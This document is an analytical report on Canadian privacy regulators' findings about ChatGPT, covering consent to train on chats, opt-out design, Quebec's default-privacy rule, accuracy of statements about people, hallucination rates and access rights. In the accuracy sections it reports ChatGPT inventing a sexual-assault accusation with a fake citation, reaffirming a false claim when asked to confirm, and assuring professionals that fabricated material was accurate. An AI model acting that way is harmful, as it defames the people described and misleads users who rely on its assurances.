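The regulators considered training on a sample of conversations proportionate, so they found that part of the complaint not well-founded. But a proportionate practice can still require consent. OpenAI argued that it had implied consent because users chose to type their personal information into ChatGPT after the company had explained, in notices, policies and help pages, how it would use that information.

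### What users saw

People who opened an account saw a notice: "Don't share sensitive info. Chats may be reviewed and used to train our models." A "Learn more" link led to a help article. To continue, users clicked "Okay, let's go" on the website or "Continue" in the mobile app. Investigators who tested the service found that account holders saw this notice only once.

In April 2024, OpenAI opened the web version of ChatGPT to people without an account. They saw the notice once per session, but only after they sent a first prompt and received a reply. By then OpenAI had collected what they typed.

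The advice was also hard to follow. Someone asking whether an antidepressant is safe to take with another drug, for example, has to name the antidepressant.

### Why three regulators required express consent

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its British Columbia and Alberta counterparts found that OpenAI needed express consent to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on users' conversations.

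The first was the sensitivity of the information in the chats. A single notice could not keep sensitive information out, and a second person using the same account might never have seen the notice. The opinions and characteristics that OpenAI's old filter left in could reveal a person's health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The regulators accepted that separating chats from user accounts made it harder to draw conclusions about individual users, but some sensitive information would still have remained.

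The second was what users could reasonably expect. The regulators considered that many early users did not understand what training on their information involved, or that human trainers might read their conversations. Some might have found an explanation in the privacy policy or help pages, but not everyone reads them.

OpenAI said it had been open about training on users' conversations since ChatGPT's release. The regulators' findings on transparency are better evidence against this claim than their remark about unread policies. Until June 2023, OpenAI's privacy policy discussed users' information only in connection with providing the service and did not mention training, so even a user who read the whole policy at launch would not have learned about the practice from it.

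OpenAI also pointed out that most users had to click a button after seeing the notice. The click is weak evidence that they agreed to training, because it only took them into ChatGPT. Anyone who wanted to use the service without having their conversations used for training had to take a separate step elsewhere.

### How the opt-out changed

Training on chats may be useful to OpenAI, but it is not integral to answering them. The regulators therefore held that users must be free to refuse it. OpenAI changed the way to do so several times:

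| Date | How users could refuse training |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Contact OpenAI's support service |
| February 2023 | Fill in an online form |
| April 2023 | Turn off chat history in the account settings, which also kept new chats out of training |
| October 2023 | Use a new privacy request portal, to which OpenAI moved the form |
| April 2024 | Turn off training and keep chat history, or start a "temporary chat" that OpenAI does not use for training |
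| April to June 2024 | Turn off training without having an account |
| 4 November 2025 | OpenAI fixes a fault that had hidden the setting from some people using ChatGPT without an account in a phone's browser |

According to the technology site BGR, OpenAI also renamed the setting from "Chat History & Training" to "Improve the model for everyone". In the new label, OpenAI mentions a benefit to other people, but not that it trains on the user's own chats.

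The regulators' main criticism was that from April 2023 to April 2024 the setting tied training to chat history, so users who wanted to keep their old conversations had to leave training on. They called this a "deceptive design pattern", a term for interfaces that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. They classed it as "forced action", in which a service makes people accept something unnecessary to get something they want.

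OpenAI can store a chat for its author to reread without training a model on it, and its own change in April 2024 is good evidence that the two functions need not be linked. "Forced" is a little too strong, however, because users could still refuse through the online form or by contacting the company. The regulators acknowledged this and concluded only that the design may have discouraged some people from opting out. That conclusion is fair, since someone who had found the official setting had little reason to look for another way.

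### What the low opt-out rate shows

OpenAI told the regulators that a "negligible" number of users in Canada had opted out by October 2023. The published findings do not give the number.

It would be easy to conclude that almost nobody minded. The regulators gave three reasons for caution:

1. People who did not know about the training had no reason to look for a way to refuse it.
2. Some who did know may have been unwilling to lose their chat history.
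3. The setting was not always available to people who used ChatGPT on their phones without an account.

The first two reasons are convincing. The third, a fault affecting people who used ChatGPT without an account, cannot explain the October 2023 figure because ChatGPT required an account until April 2024.

The figure shows that the default determined what happened to nearly everyone's chats, but not how many people would have agreed if OpenAI had asked. Better evidence would be the opt-out rate after April 2024, when refusing no longer meant losing chat history, or a test in which new users had to choose yes or no, but the regulators cited neither.

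The low opt-out rate also weakens part of the regulators' reasoning on proportionality. They had counted the opt-out among the measures that reduced the risk to users, but so few people used it that it cannot have reduced the risk much. Most of the protection must have come from the other measures, such as filtering.

### Consent for later models

The federal regulator accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent to train later models on users' conversations. It gave much the same reasons as for web data, and concluded that users may now reasonably expect OpenAI to train on some of their conversations.

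This argument is more persuasive for conversations than for scraped pages. Users give their words directly to OpenAI, see at least one notice and can turn training off. If they read the notice and keep using ChatGPT, a regulator can reasonably infer that they consent to the training.

The weakness in the federal regulator's reasoning about expectations is that it covers only users, but users also write about other people. Suppose Anna Novak's neighbour asks ChatGPT how to help Anna now that she has multiple sclerosis, and includes her name. The neighbour may know that OpenAI trains its models on conversations, but Anna does not know that this conversation exists.

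The British Columbia and Alberta regulators made no finding about conversations used for later models. They said that the fundamental problem remained with web data, which supplies most of the training text. They therefore left open whether a company could lawfully train on its users' chats if it had obtained the rest of its data properly.

OpenAI would probably have a better chance of establishing consent for users' conversations than it had for scraped data. Both provincial Acts recognise consent by notice, and OpenAI already gives its users a notice and a way to refuse. The dispute would be about whether one brief notice is enough, and whether it is reasonable to train on conversations in which people discuss their health or their marriages. The user's consent by notice would still not cover other people mentioned in the conversation, such as Anna.

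### Why Quebec accepted the notice for most users

Quebec's CAI was more lenient about the notice. In the preliminary report, it had considered the information inadequate for users with or without an account. It changed its view on account holders after OpenAI described an additional window that warned users about sensitive information and told them that the company might review their chats or use them to improve its services. The window appeared when someone created an account on the website or first opened the mobile app, and app users saw it again after creating an account. It linked to help articles explaining that OpenAI trained on chats by default.

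The CAI concluded that people who had an account or had downloaded the app had received enough information and had validly consented. It could reach this result on much the same facts as the other regulators because the test under Quebec's law is whether the business clearly explained what the information was for. Unlike the others, the CAI did not have to decide whether users would have expected the training without a better explanation.

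The CAI's conclusion is still generous to OpenAI for the early months. The CAI relied partly on the privacy policy, which it said informed users about training in clear and simple language. But the policy did not mention training until June 2023, and OpenAI did not publish a French version until May 2024. The CAI did not limit its finding to the period after these changes.

The CAI did not change its view about people using the web version without an account, because the notice appeared after OpenAI had already collected their first message. Small print under the message box stated that sending a message meant accepting the terms of use and acknowledging the privacy policy, with links to both, but the CAI held that this did not properly inform people in time. OpenAI has promised that by early August 2026 it will show the notice before the first message.

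### Quebec's rule on privacy by default

The CAI accepted most users' consent but found that OpenAI had broken section 9.1 of the Quebec Act, in force since 22 September 2023. That section applies to a business that collects personal information through a technological product or service that it offers to the public and that has privacy settings. Those settings must provide "the highest level of confidentiality by default", without the user having to do anything.

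The CAI found that ChatGPT was a "technological product or service" under the Quebec Act. The Act does not define that term, so the CAI borrowed a definition from the province's health information law. That definition includes applications and software used to collect, keep or use information. ChatGPT had a setting that turned training on or off. Keeping training off was more private, but OpenAI had turned it on by default.

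A user could therefore validly consent to training even though OpenAI's default setting broke the law. For account holders in Quebec, the default became unlawful only when section 9.1 took effect.

Section 9.1 applies only to products that have privacy settings. It applied to OpenAI partly because the company had added a training control in April 2023. A company that offered no privacy settings might not be subject to it, although it would still have to tell people about their right to withdraw consent.

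### OpenAI's arguments against the rule

OpenAI first argued that training was a secondary use of conversations, because it collects them mainly to answer users. It said the Quebec Act's exceptions for compatible uses and research could therefore apply. The CAI replied that these exceptions concern consent to later uses, whereas section 9.1 already applies when a business collects the information. It added that OpenAI's reading would give people less protection against secondary uses than against primary ones, contrary to the legislature's intent.

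The CAI's reply described the setting as allowing or preventing the "collection" of chats, which does not quite fit how it works. OpenAI has to collect a chat to answer it, and the setting determines whether OpenAI may then use that chat for training. The CAI's broader view that section 9.1 protects information throughout its life, including when a business uses it, is a better answer. If that view is right, training is not exempt from the rule just because it is a secondary use.

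The argument was also risky for OpenAI. If training were a secondary use and none of the exceptions applied, Quebec law would require express consent to use any sensitive information in the chats.

OpenAI next argued that users had activated training themselves by clicking "Continue" and accepting its terms and privacy policy. The CAI answered that this gave people a choice about whether to use ChatGPT, while section 9.1 is supposed to give them a choice about whether to allow more intrusive settings. The CAI's answer is convincing because many apps ask new users to accept their terms, and section 9.1 would have very little effect if that were enough.

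### Does "confidentiality" cover use inside a company?

OpenAI's most serious argument relied on the French text of the law, which refers to *paramètres de confidentialité*. OpenAI argued that confidentiality means keeping information from people not authorised to see it, while privacy is broader and can include how a company uses information internally. On this reading, section 9.1 would cover a setting that makes a social media profile public, but not one that lets OpenAI train on chats it already holds. OpenAI cited a July 2020 government analysis of the bill as support.

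The CAI relied on several points in reply:

- People normally understand privacy settings to include control over what a company collects and what it does with the information.
- The Act protects the public, so regulators and courts should read it broadly.
- A memorandum to cabinet from the minister, Sonia LeBel, described privacy settings as "primarily" about data sharing, which implies that they can cover other things too.
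- The memorandum invoked the principle of privacy by default. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, had described this as automatic protection for people who do nothing.
- The English version of section 9.1 uses the term "privacy settings".
- An annotated edition of the Act explains that technology must, by default, collect or share as little personal information as possible.

Some of this evidence also supports OpenAI's position. According to the memorandum, the aim is to prevent personal information from becoming accessible to an indeterminate number of people without the individual's involvement, which sounds much more like disclosure than training. The English text refers to "privacy settings" but then requires the highest level of "confidentiality", so each side can cite a word that supports it.

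The rule's purpose supports the CAI's interpretation. Default settings matter most to people who never change them, and these people may object to a company using their conversations itself as much as to the company sharing them. But the rule's wording is less clear than the CAI suggested, and a court could reasonably interpret it differently.

The CAI also argued that, even if the narrow reading is correct, training is not purely internal, since a model trained on conversations can sometimes disclose information from them to other users. This argument was stronger for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than it is for current models, because the new filter makes such disclosures less likely.

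OpenAI also asked the CAI to resolve any ambiguity in light of Charter rights, including freedom of expression. The CAI found no real ambiguity. Even if there were some, it is hard to see how the rule would restrict much expression, since people could still ask ChatGPT the same questions and receive answers with training off by default.

### The default in Quebec now

The Commission d’accès à l’information recommended that OpenAI change its settings so that it trains on chats only if users turn the feature on. OpenAI's promises to the regulators do not include this change.

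OpenAI's help pages indicate that training is still on by default. In June 2026, the *Data Controls FAQ* stated that data sharing was "enabled by default" for personal Free, Plus and Pro users. In August, *How your data is used to improve model performance* still described training on ChatGPT conversations "unless you opt out", with no exception for Quebec. A September copy of the general *Privacy Policy* (2026) links to separate texts for readers in Europe, the United States and South Korea, but not for Canadians. These pages do not rule out a different setting inside the product for Quebec users, but it would be strange for OpenAI not to mention such a change in its instructions.

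The company has instead given Canadians more information. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Shane Bauer pointed to a new blog post about how the company may use people's data for training and which controls they have. The post may help users make a choice, but section 9.1 is meant to protect even those who never read it.

OpenAI explains that opting out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, even if it is about an illness. The ChatGPT setting also does not change a separate control in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, for training on a user's full working environment.

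A private default is feasible, because OpenAI already provides one for business customers. If it did the same for individuals in Quebec, it would probably lose many of their chats as training data, since people tend not to change their settings. But OpenAI told the regulators that it trains on only a small subset of conversations, so losing most of those from one province is unlikely to harm its models much. It may be more concerned that other governments would ask for the same default.

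The CAI classed the consent issue as unresolved and reserved the right to investigate further or issue an order about the default. If it issues an order and OpenAI challenges it, a court may have to decide whether a Quebecer's "confidentiality" settings cover what OpenAI does with a conversation after answering the user.

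## What ChatGPT says about people

A model trained on web pages and conversations can reveal personal information from them to anyone who asks. It can also generate statements about people that appear in no source. The regulators therefore examined ChatGPT's answers as well as its training data. They asked whether OpenAI had consent to disclose the personal information in those answers and whether it had taken reasonable steps to make that information accurate.

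These duties protect people from different harms. If ChatGPT correctly told a stranger that Anna Novak has multiple sclerosis, OpenAI would have disclosed her diagnosis without her consent. If it told him that she had a fraud conviction when she had none, the harm would come from the falsehood.

### Private details in answers

OpenAI told the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold "private or sensitive information", such as home addresses, even if the details were on the open web and the person was well known. It reported uncorroborated success rates for this of 98% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4.

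At face value, GPT-3.5 let through about one test request in fifty, and GPT-4 blocked them all. The published findings do not include the number of requests OpenAI tried, so it is unclear how reliable GPT-4's perfect score is. If GPT-4 blocked 300 out of 300, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

OpenAI measured the disclosure of a much narrower category of information than personal information under Canadian law. The company said it had no metrics to determine whether its models would disclose opinions or rumours about people. If a model withheld a teacher's telephone number but repeated gossip about her drinking, OpenAI would count the first as a success and not count the second at all. The gossip could do her more damage, and it is harder to block because it lacks the recognisable form of a telephone number.

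OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT mostly returns information about public figures and others with a large online presence. It said that private individuals appear so rarely in the training text that the models are unlikely to reproduce anything about them, and that a web search would be more likely to find such information. This argument is reasonable for true information but less reassuring for false information, because a model that has seen little text about a person has less information to draw on if it answers anyway. The regulators declined to compare the amount of personal information that ChatGPT and search engines return, and repeated that ChatGPT can invent statements.

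The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI needed express consent to disclose sensitive information, or information that people would not reasonably expect it to disclose. They considered that people who are not public figures would not expect any disclosure about themselves. Even a public figure might not expect some disclosures, depending on the information and the circumstances. OpenAI did not have valid consent, so it broke all three laws.

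The regulators' conclusions followed those they reached on training. The federal regulator accepted that the filtering tool and other safeguards may significantly reduce the risk, and classed the problem as conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators held that their provinces' stricter consent rules also apply to disclosure. They left the problem unresolved but declined to rule on later models. Quebec's CAI found a breach for the same reasons it gave on web data and conversations.

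### When the four laws require accuracy

| Law | What it requires | Result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, Principle 4.6 | Information must be as accurate, complete and up to date as its purpose requires | Breach |
| Alberta Act, s. 33 | A business must make a reasonable effort to ensure that information it collects, uses or discloses is accurate and complete, as far as is reasonable for its purposes | Breach |
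| BC Act, s. 33 | A business must make a reasonable effort on accuracy if it is likely to use the information for a decision that affects the person, or to disclose it to another organisation | Breach in those situations |
| Quebec Act, s. 11 | Information must be up to date and accurate when a business uses it to make a decision about the person | No finding of a breach |

The CAI made no finding against OpenAI on accuracy because the evidence did not show that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make decisions about people. It still encouraged the company to follow the accuracy recommendations. The joint report's discussion of accuracy opens by attributing the finding of a breach to "the Offices" in general, which is too broad because it includes the CAI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* correctly lists no Quebec finding on this issue.

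Suppose Anna applies to rent a flat in Montreal. The property company asks ChatGPT about her, and ChatGPT wrongly says that a previous landlord evicted her. If the company relied on that answer, Quebec's accuracy duty would fall on it because it makes the decision. This allocation of responsibility is coherent, but the company cannot see where the statement came from, and Anna may never learn why she didn't get the flat.

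British Columbia's regulator found a breach only where someone used ChatGPT's output to make a decision affecting the person it described, or where OpenAI disclosed the output to another organisation. Disclosure is the stronger of these two grounds. If a property company in Vancouver asked ChatGPT the same question, OpenAI would be disclosing a false statement about Anna to another organisation.

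The ground based on decisions is doubtful because section 33 concerns information that "the organization" is likely to use for a decision. OpenAI was the organization under investigation, but its customers made the decisions. The section also applies only to information the organization has collected, and OpenAI could argue that it never collected a statement its own model invented.

### Accurate enough for what?

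None of the laws requires perfect accuracy. Under PIPEDA, how accurate personal information must be depends on the purpose it is used for, so much of the argument was about what ChatGPT is for. OpenAI said its general purpose was to develop and deploy models that produce relevant text by predicting the next likely word, and that the likeliest word is not always the most accurate. If the whole purpose were to produce plausible text, a fluent but false biography would fulfill it, and the duty of accuracy would require almost nothing.

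The regulators looked at OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review, but allowed people to use ChatGPT to support those decisions. The policies also allowed tailored legal or medical advice if a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anyone could ask ChatGPT for a person's biography. The regulators accepted that someone writing a wedding speech needs less accuracy than someone assessing a job or housing application, where an invented fact could seriously harm the applicant.

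This is the better reading of the statute. A company that offers a text predictor for particular uses can owe people a duty, even though the predictor itself cannot. How the product works internally does not determine its purpose. For example, the publisher of a telephone directory would still be responsible for wrong numbers if it described the directory's purpose as printing digits.

OpenAI's account of the technology also leaves out something that developers can control. The regulators noted that many experts consider false statements inherent to language models, but a model that is sometimes wrong can still decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

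| Model | Right | Wrong | No specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-Thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The models gave about the same number of right answers, but the older one gave nearly three times as many wrong ones because it almost never declined to answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports OpenAI's explanation that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", which encourages models to guess. Developers can therefore meet a duty to take reasonable steps, but their chatbots will say "I don't know" more often.

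The regulators reasoned that users need to understand how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people are, so that they can judge whether an answer is good enough for their purpose. They did not base their finding on a failure to train ChatGPT to decline. Their reasoning turned much of the accuracy duty into a duty to inform users. This approach is practical because ChatGPT has so many uses that OpenAI cannot know what each answer is for. Its weakness is that the warning goes to the property company rather than to Anna, the person the false statement is about.

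### Where "20 to 50%" comes from

The regulators wrote that 20 to 50% of ChatGPT's answers were factually inaccurate in OpenAI's own tests. They derived this range from the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI compared its models using nine internal sets of questions on learning, technology, writing, history, mathematics, science, recommendations, code and business. A score of 100% would mean that every answer agreed with an ideal human response.

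- GPT-4 scored about 70 to 80%, depending on the category, so 20 to 30% of its answers were wrong.
- GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average, or about 51 to 61%, so 39 to 49% of its answers were wrong.

Error rates ranged from about 20% to about 50%. The upper end matters because GPT-3.5 was the more widely used model at the time.

OpenAI objected, correctly, that these tests were not meant to represent the system's overall accuracy or to assess answers containing personal information. The range describes answers to test questions, but the regulators wrote as if it described the answers users received. Scores on mathematics and code are also poor evidence of how accurate ChatGPT's biographies are.

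When the regulators asked for figures about people, OpenAI referred them to an outside study in which ChatGPT had the lowest hallucination rate among leading AI services, at 3%. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. But the study measured only how often models add such statements when they summarise a document supplied by the user, which is much easier than answering a question about someone from memory.

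After further questions, OpenAI confirmed that it had not assessed the general accuracy of what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced about individuals. Its only evaluations of this kind dealt with false criminal claims.

That admission supports the regulators' finding better than the 20 to 50% range does. OpenAI knew that its models made false statements about people and considered some of them serious enough to test for. But it could not tell users or the regulators how often an ordinary answer about a person was wrong.

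### False accusations and a stubborn error

The regulators cited press reports about people whom ChatGPT had falsely accused. In April 2023, an American law professor reported that ChatGPT had accused him of sexual assault and cited a nonexistent article. The same month, an Australian mayor was preparing a defamation suit over a false claim linking him to bribery. OpenAI told the regulators that he did not pursue the suit.

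The invented article is especially troubling because a careful reader might take a citation as evidence that the accusation was true. OpenAI dealt with some of these cases after they came to light, but did not assure the regulators that similar ones were unlikely in future.

In the regulators' own testing, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had been involved in a research project, then confidently repeated the claim when the testers asked it to confirm. This shows that asking ChatGPT whether it is sure is a poor way to check an answer. One example can't establish how often such errors occur, and the regulators published no error rate from their tests. They also pointed to professionals, including a British Columbia lawyer, who had relied on material that ChatGPT invented. Some had asked ChatGPT whether the material was accurate, and it had assured them that it was.

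The regulators blamed the training data for part of the problem. Social media and forums contain much subjective or biased writing about other people, which the regulators considered poorly suited to training a model that answers factual questions. OpenAI wanted this text for its informal language, but a model trained on it can learn the claims along with the style. This explains how ChatGPT might repeat an old rumour, but not how it produced the article about the law professor, which it could not have copied from anywhere.

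### Small warnings and missing sources

OpenAI replied that it displayed prominent notices telling users not to rely on the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's output. A permanent line at the bottom of the page read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The regulators did not consider this line prominent because it was in small grey type under the prompt box, away from the answer, and many people could miss it.

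Some answers included cautions such as "as of my last update in…", but ChatGPT did not add these by default. In some tests it gave a caution in its first reply but left it out of later ones, even after the user had logged out and returned to the conversation. These cautions warned that information might be out of date, not that it might never have been true, as with the accusation against the law professor.

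Users who noticed the warning often had no good way to check a statement about a person. GPT-3.5 never gave its sources, and GPT-4 gave them only when it had searched the web. Without a source, users would have to look through an unspecified range of websites and datasets. Even if they found nothing, the statement might have come from a page that disappeared after OpenAI copied it.

The regulators emphasized the warning, a line of grey text, because they tied accuracy to the user's purpose. To judge whether an answer is good enough for that purpose, users need to see the warning, know roughly how often ChatGPT is wrong about people, and be able to check the answer. The regulators found that OpenAI had fallen short on all three.

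### Why the later figures do not form a trend

OpenAI's response to the preliminary report included newer test results, some of them about people. The error rate of about 1% in these results can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of up to half of all answers, because OpenAI was counting different things.

| Result | Models | What OpenAI counted | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–50% wrong | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Test answers that did not match an ideal response | Nine general categories |
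| 15.5–70% right, 41% on average | From gpt-oss-20b (lowest) to GPT-4.5 (highest) | Questions answered correctly without web search | Publicly accessible facts about people (PersonQA) |
| 0.7–3.7% wrong | GPT-5-Thinking | False claims within long answers, with and without web search | Concepts, places, people and biographies |

The 59% average on PersonQA counts questions the models declined to answer as well as those they got wrong, so it does not mean that 59% of their statements about people were false. Techzine reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (the document that gives the model's test results) listed a hallucination rate of 19% on PersonQA. In the regulators' figures, the same model failed to answer 30% of the questions correctly. Unanswered questions may account for some of the difference, and OpenAI may also have run the test more than once.

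The average also gives equal weight to every model, including gpt-oss-20b, a small model that people can download and run themselves, so it does not describe what a typical ChatGPT user would have seen. The list did not include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The regulators could still fairly call the results relatively low, because even the best model on the list missed three questions in ten.

The GPT-5-Thinking results come from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed answers:

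| Type of question | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, such as the relationship between Edison and Tesla | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Specific people, places and things | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Biographies of notable people | 1.0% | 3.7% |

These percentages are much lower than the earlier ones partly because a long answer contains many separate claims. Suppose a biography makes 30 claims, each with an independent 3.7% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.963^30, or about 68%. With web search and a 1% error rate, it would be about 26%. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would lower both figures.

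Other OpenAI results show the same gap. AIGazine reports that GPT-5 Thinking got about 1.1% of its claims wrong on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, but 7.3% of its answers contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 0.8% and 5.8%.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5-Thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than its earlier model o3. Both models were tested on the same benchmarks, so the comparison is good evidence of progress. The regulators wrote that the results "would appear to corroborate" OpenAI's claim that hallucinations had become less frequent. That slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, since OpenAI produced both the results and the claim. The biographies were also of notable people, about whom there is plenty of text, so they are a poor guide to what ChatGPT would produce about someone less well known, such as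 Anna Novak.

### Figures for the current models

OpenAI's newer system cards report further improvement, but they mostly compare one model with another on difficult prompts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 in conversations where users had flagged a mistake, and repeated the flagged mistake significantly less often.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a larger change in the August update to ChatGPT. The new version of Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on fact-heavy conversations, conversations with flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna improved by more than 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions, but by only about 30% on the two kinds of conversation.

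In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in flagged conversations. In November, GPT-6.2 became available in ChatGPT on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) cites the model's system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 hallucinates much less than GPT-6 Sol in flagged cases. Its error rate was about the same as GPT-6 Sol's on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones.

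Multiplying these reductions together does not give ChatGPT's current error rate, because the models and prompts differ between comparisons. OpenAI warns that results on such hard prompts do not show how often errors occur in everyday use. Comparisons using flagged conversations may also exaggerate progress, because the older model starts at a disadvantage if it made some of the flagged mistakes.

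The more important problem for the Canadian case is that the hallucination tests in the July, August and September cards have no separate results for answers about people. The October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists only one hallucination test, again on flagged conversations. Yet OpenAI had told the regulators that it was using system cards to communicate how accurate its models were about individuals. The hallucination sections of these newer cards show that the models have improved, but not how often they are wrong about people, which is what the regulators had asked.

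### Web search and the federal remedy

The federal regulator classed the accuracy problem as conditionally resolved. OpenAI had pointed to the newer test results, its filtering tool and a web search feature it introduced in October 2024. It also promised that its blog post for Canadians would link to an updated help article, "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?".

Masking names can stop a model from learning some false statements about private people, but the model can still generate new ones, so the search feature matters more for accuracy. ChatGPT searches when the model determines that it may need newer or more specific information, or when the user turns search on, and then provides links that the user can check.

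Search seems to help most with people. In the GPT-5-Thinking results, it cut the error rate for biographies by almost three-quarters, compared with about a third for concepts. The federal regulator acknowledged that search did not fully address its concerns, because ChatGPT does not always search.

Search also carries a privacy risk. In the regulators' tests, GPT-4 disclosed more personal information when it searched the web than GPT-3.5 did when asked the same questions. The filtering tool works on training data, so it does not change live pages ChatGPT reads while answering. If the post about Anna's illness were still online, a search could retrieve her name and diagnosis together, and her privacy would depend on the model refusing to repeat them. The regulators welcomed cited sources, provided that OpenAI implements the feature in a way that protects privacy, but they had no details of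 how GPT-4 selected the websites it used.

The remedy does the least to improve the warnings. The regulators had criticised the disclaimer's size, colour and position, but the accuracy measures that the federal regulator cited do not include a more prominent disclaimer. A help article linked from a blog post will reach only people who look for it. It will not help the subject of a false answer, who must first discover an answer that another user received and then ask OpenAI to correct it.

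## Access, correction, deletion and retention

People who object to what OpenAI holds or generates about them can ask for the data in their ChatGPT account, the text about them in the training data, or a change in ChatGPT's answers about them. OpenAI can find account data fairly easily because it stores it by user. But it does not sort its training text by person, and a trained model consists of numerical weights, with no entries for individual people.

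All four regulators found that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to see, correct and delete their information in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The federal regulator and Quebec's CAI class the issue as conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators found the same breaches but did not declare them resolved.

### Account data and the export tool

Under the right of access, a person can ask a business for a copy of their information, and can ask how the business has used it and which third parties have received it. In Quebec, a business must provide computerised information as an intelligible transcript.

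OpenAI told the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners that the vast majority of access requests concern ChatGPT accounts. Logged-in users can request a copy of their data through the "Export Data" tool in their settings. OpenAI then emails them a link, which expires after 24 hours, to a zip file containing their conversations, their email address, an identifier that OpenAI assigned them, and details such as the title and time of each chat.

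The regulators approved of self-service in principle, but they found several faults in this tool:

- Some of the data came in JSON, a format meant for exchanging data between programs. The files had names such as "model_comparisons.json", took technical skill to open and were very hard to read.
- The export did not tell users who else might have received their information, or whether OpenAI had withheld anything.
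- Users who emailed OpenAI to ask for their information were sent back to the export tool. Staff reviewed a request individually only if the user returned to complain about the result.
- The email with the download link mentioned a general help centre, but did not explain how to challenge the export formally.

The regulators could not understand parts of the export, so their full report says only that it was unclear whether the tool provided everything. The overview by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada states more firmly that the tool would not always do so. The full report's wording fits the evidence better, because the investigators never saw OpenAI's systems and had nothing to compare the export with. Users can't check whether their export is complete either, so OpenAI's failure to explain how to ask for more is a serious fault.

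OpenAI has since rewritten its automatic reply to access requests, and it promised clearer exports and an explanation of how to challenge them. It appears to have improved the export format. An earlier version of its help page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* described a zip file with no special way to read it. A later version describes a viewer that opens in a web browser, where users can search their conversations, preview files and read explanations of the data.

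The later version does not explain how to find out who has received the data or how to dispute its accuracy, although OpenAI may cover this in the message that comes with the export. Users who request the export from their settings may wait up to a week for it, and the link still expires after 24 hours.

### Finding one person in the training data

Suppose Anna Novak asks OpenAI for everything about her in its training data, which includes a forum post by her neighbour that mentions Anna's multiple sclerosis. OpenAI has no index that links her to that post, so its engineers would have to build a search by hand and run it over an enormous amount of text. The search would return pages about every Anna Novak and miss any post that called her only "my neighbour Anna". Somebody would then have to check which results were about her, because OpenAI might otherwise send her another woman's medical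 details.

OpenAI therefore releases training data only if it can tie the information "directly and uniquely" to the person asking. The only examples of identifiers it gave the regulators were email addresses and telephone numbers. If it cannot make the link, it tells people only whether their name appears in the data. Anna's neighbour did not post Anna's telephone number, so Anna would probably learn only that the name "Anna Novak" appears somewhere in the data.

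OpenAI has good reason to avoid disclosing one person's information to another. But its rule favours people who published their own contact details over people others wrote about, who are less likely to know what the data contains.

The regulators accepted that the search was difficult. They still found a breach, because OpenAI had collected vast amounts of personal information without robust safeguards, often from people who did not know about it. The federal regulator later accepted a remedy for three reasons:

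1. The filtering tool reduces the personal information used to train new models.
2. OpenAI said that requests for training data are exceptional, though it supplied no recent statistics.
3. Information that OpenAI cannot link uniquely to someone may not legally be that person's information.

The filtering tool is the best of these reasons, but it does not give Anna access to anything. OpenAI still keeps the unfiltered pages, and masking her name in the training copy makes the post harder to find there. The low number of requests is weak evidence, because the regulators had found that many people did not know about the collection.

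The legal point is doubtful in a case like hers. The test for personal information is whether a person is identifiable, and her neighbours could identify her from the post even if OpenAI could not. The regulators note that Quebec's law covers information that identifies someone even indirectly.

The CAI accepted that a search can sometimes be a "serious practical difficulty" under the Quebec Act. It did not decide when this difficulty excuses a company, because Quebec has a separate procedure for individual disputes over access and correction.

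### Correcting or deleting ChatGPT's answers

All four laws let people challenge inaccurate information and have it amended. Canadian privacy laws do not generally grant an explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw their consent, and a business may keep information only as long as it needs it. If it has neither consent nor another legal basis, it should delete the information.

Quebec law is more explicit. People there can have outdated or unjustified information deleted from a file. They can also require a company to stop disseminating information if the dissemination breaks the law or harms them more than it serves the public's interest in knowing.

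OpenAI described the following procedure for corrections:

1. The person applies through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email, with links to the chats and enough detail to show what is wrong.
2. OpenAI checks that the information relates to that person.
3. It tests whether the model produces the statement.
4. It assesses the case individually, taking into account whether the person is a public figure.
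5. It may fine-tune the model to correct the error. If that is not possible, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist. Filters then detect those details in prompts and answers and stop ChatGPT from responding with them.

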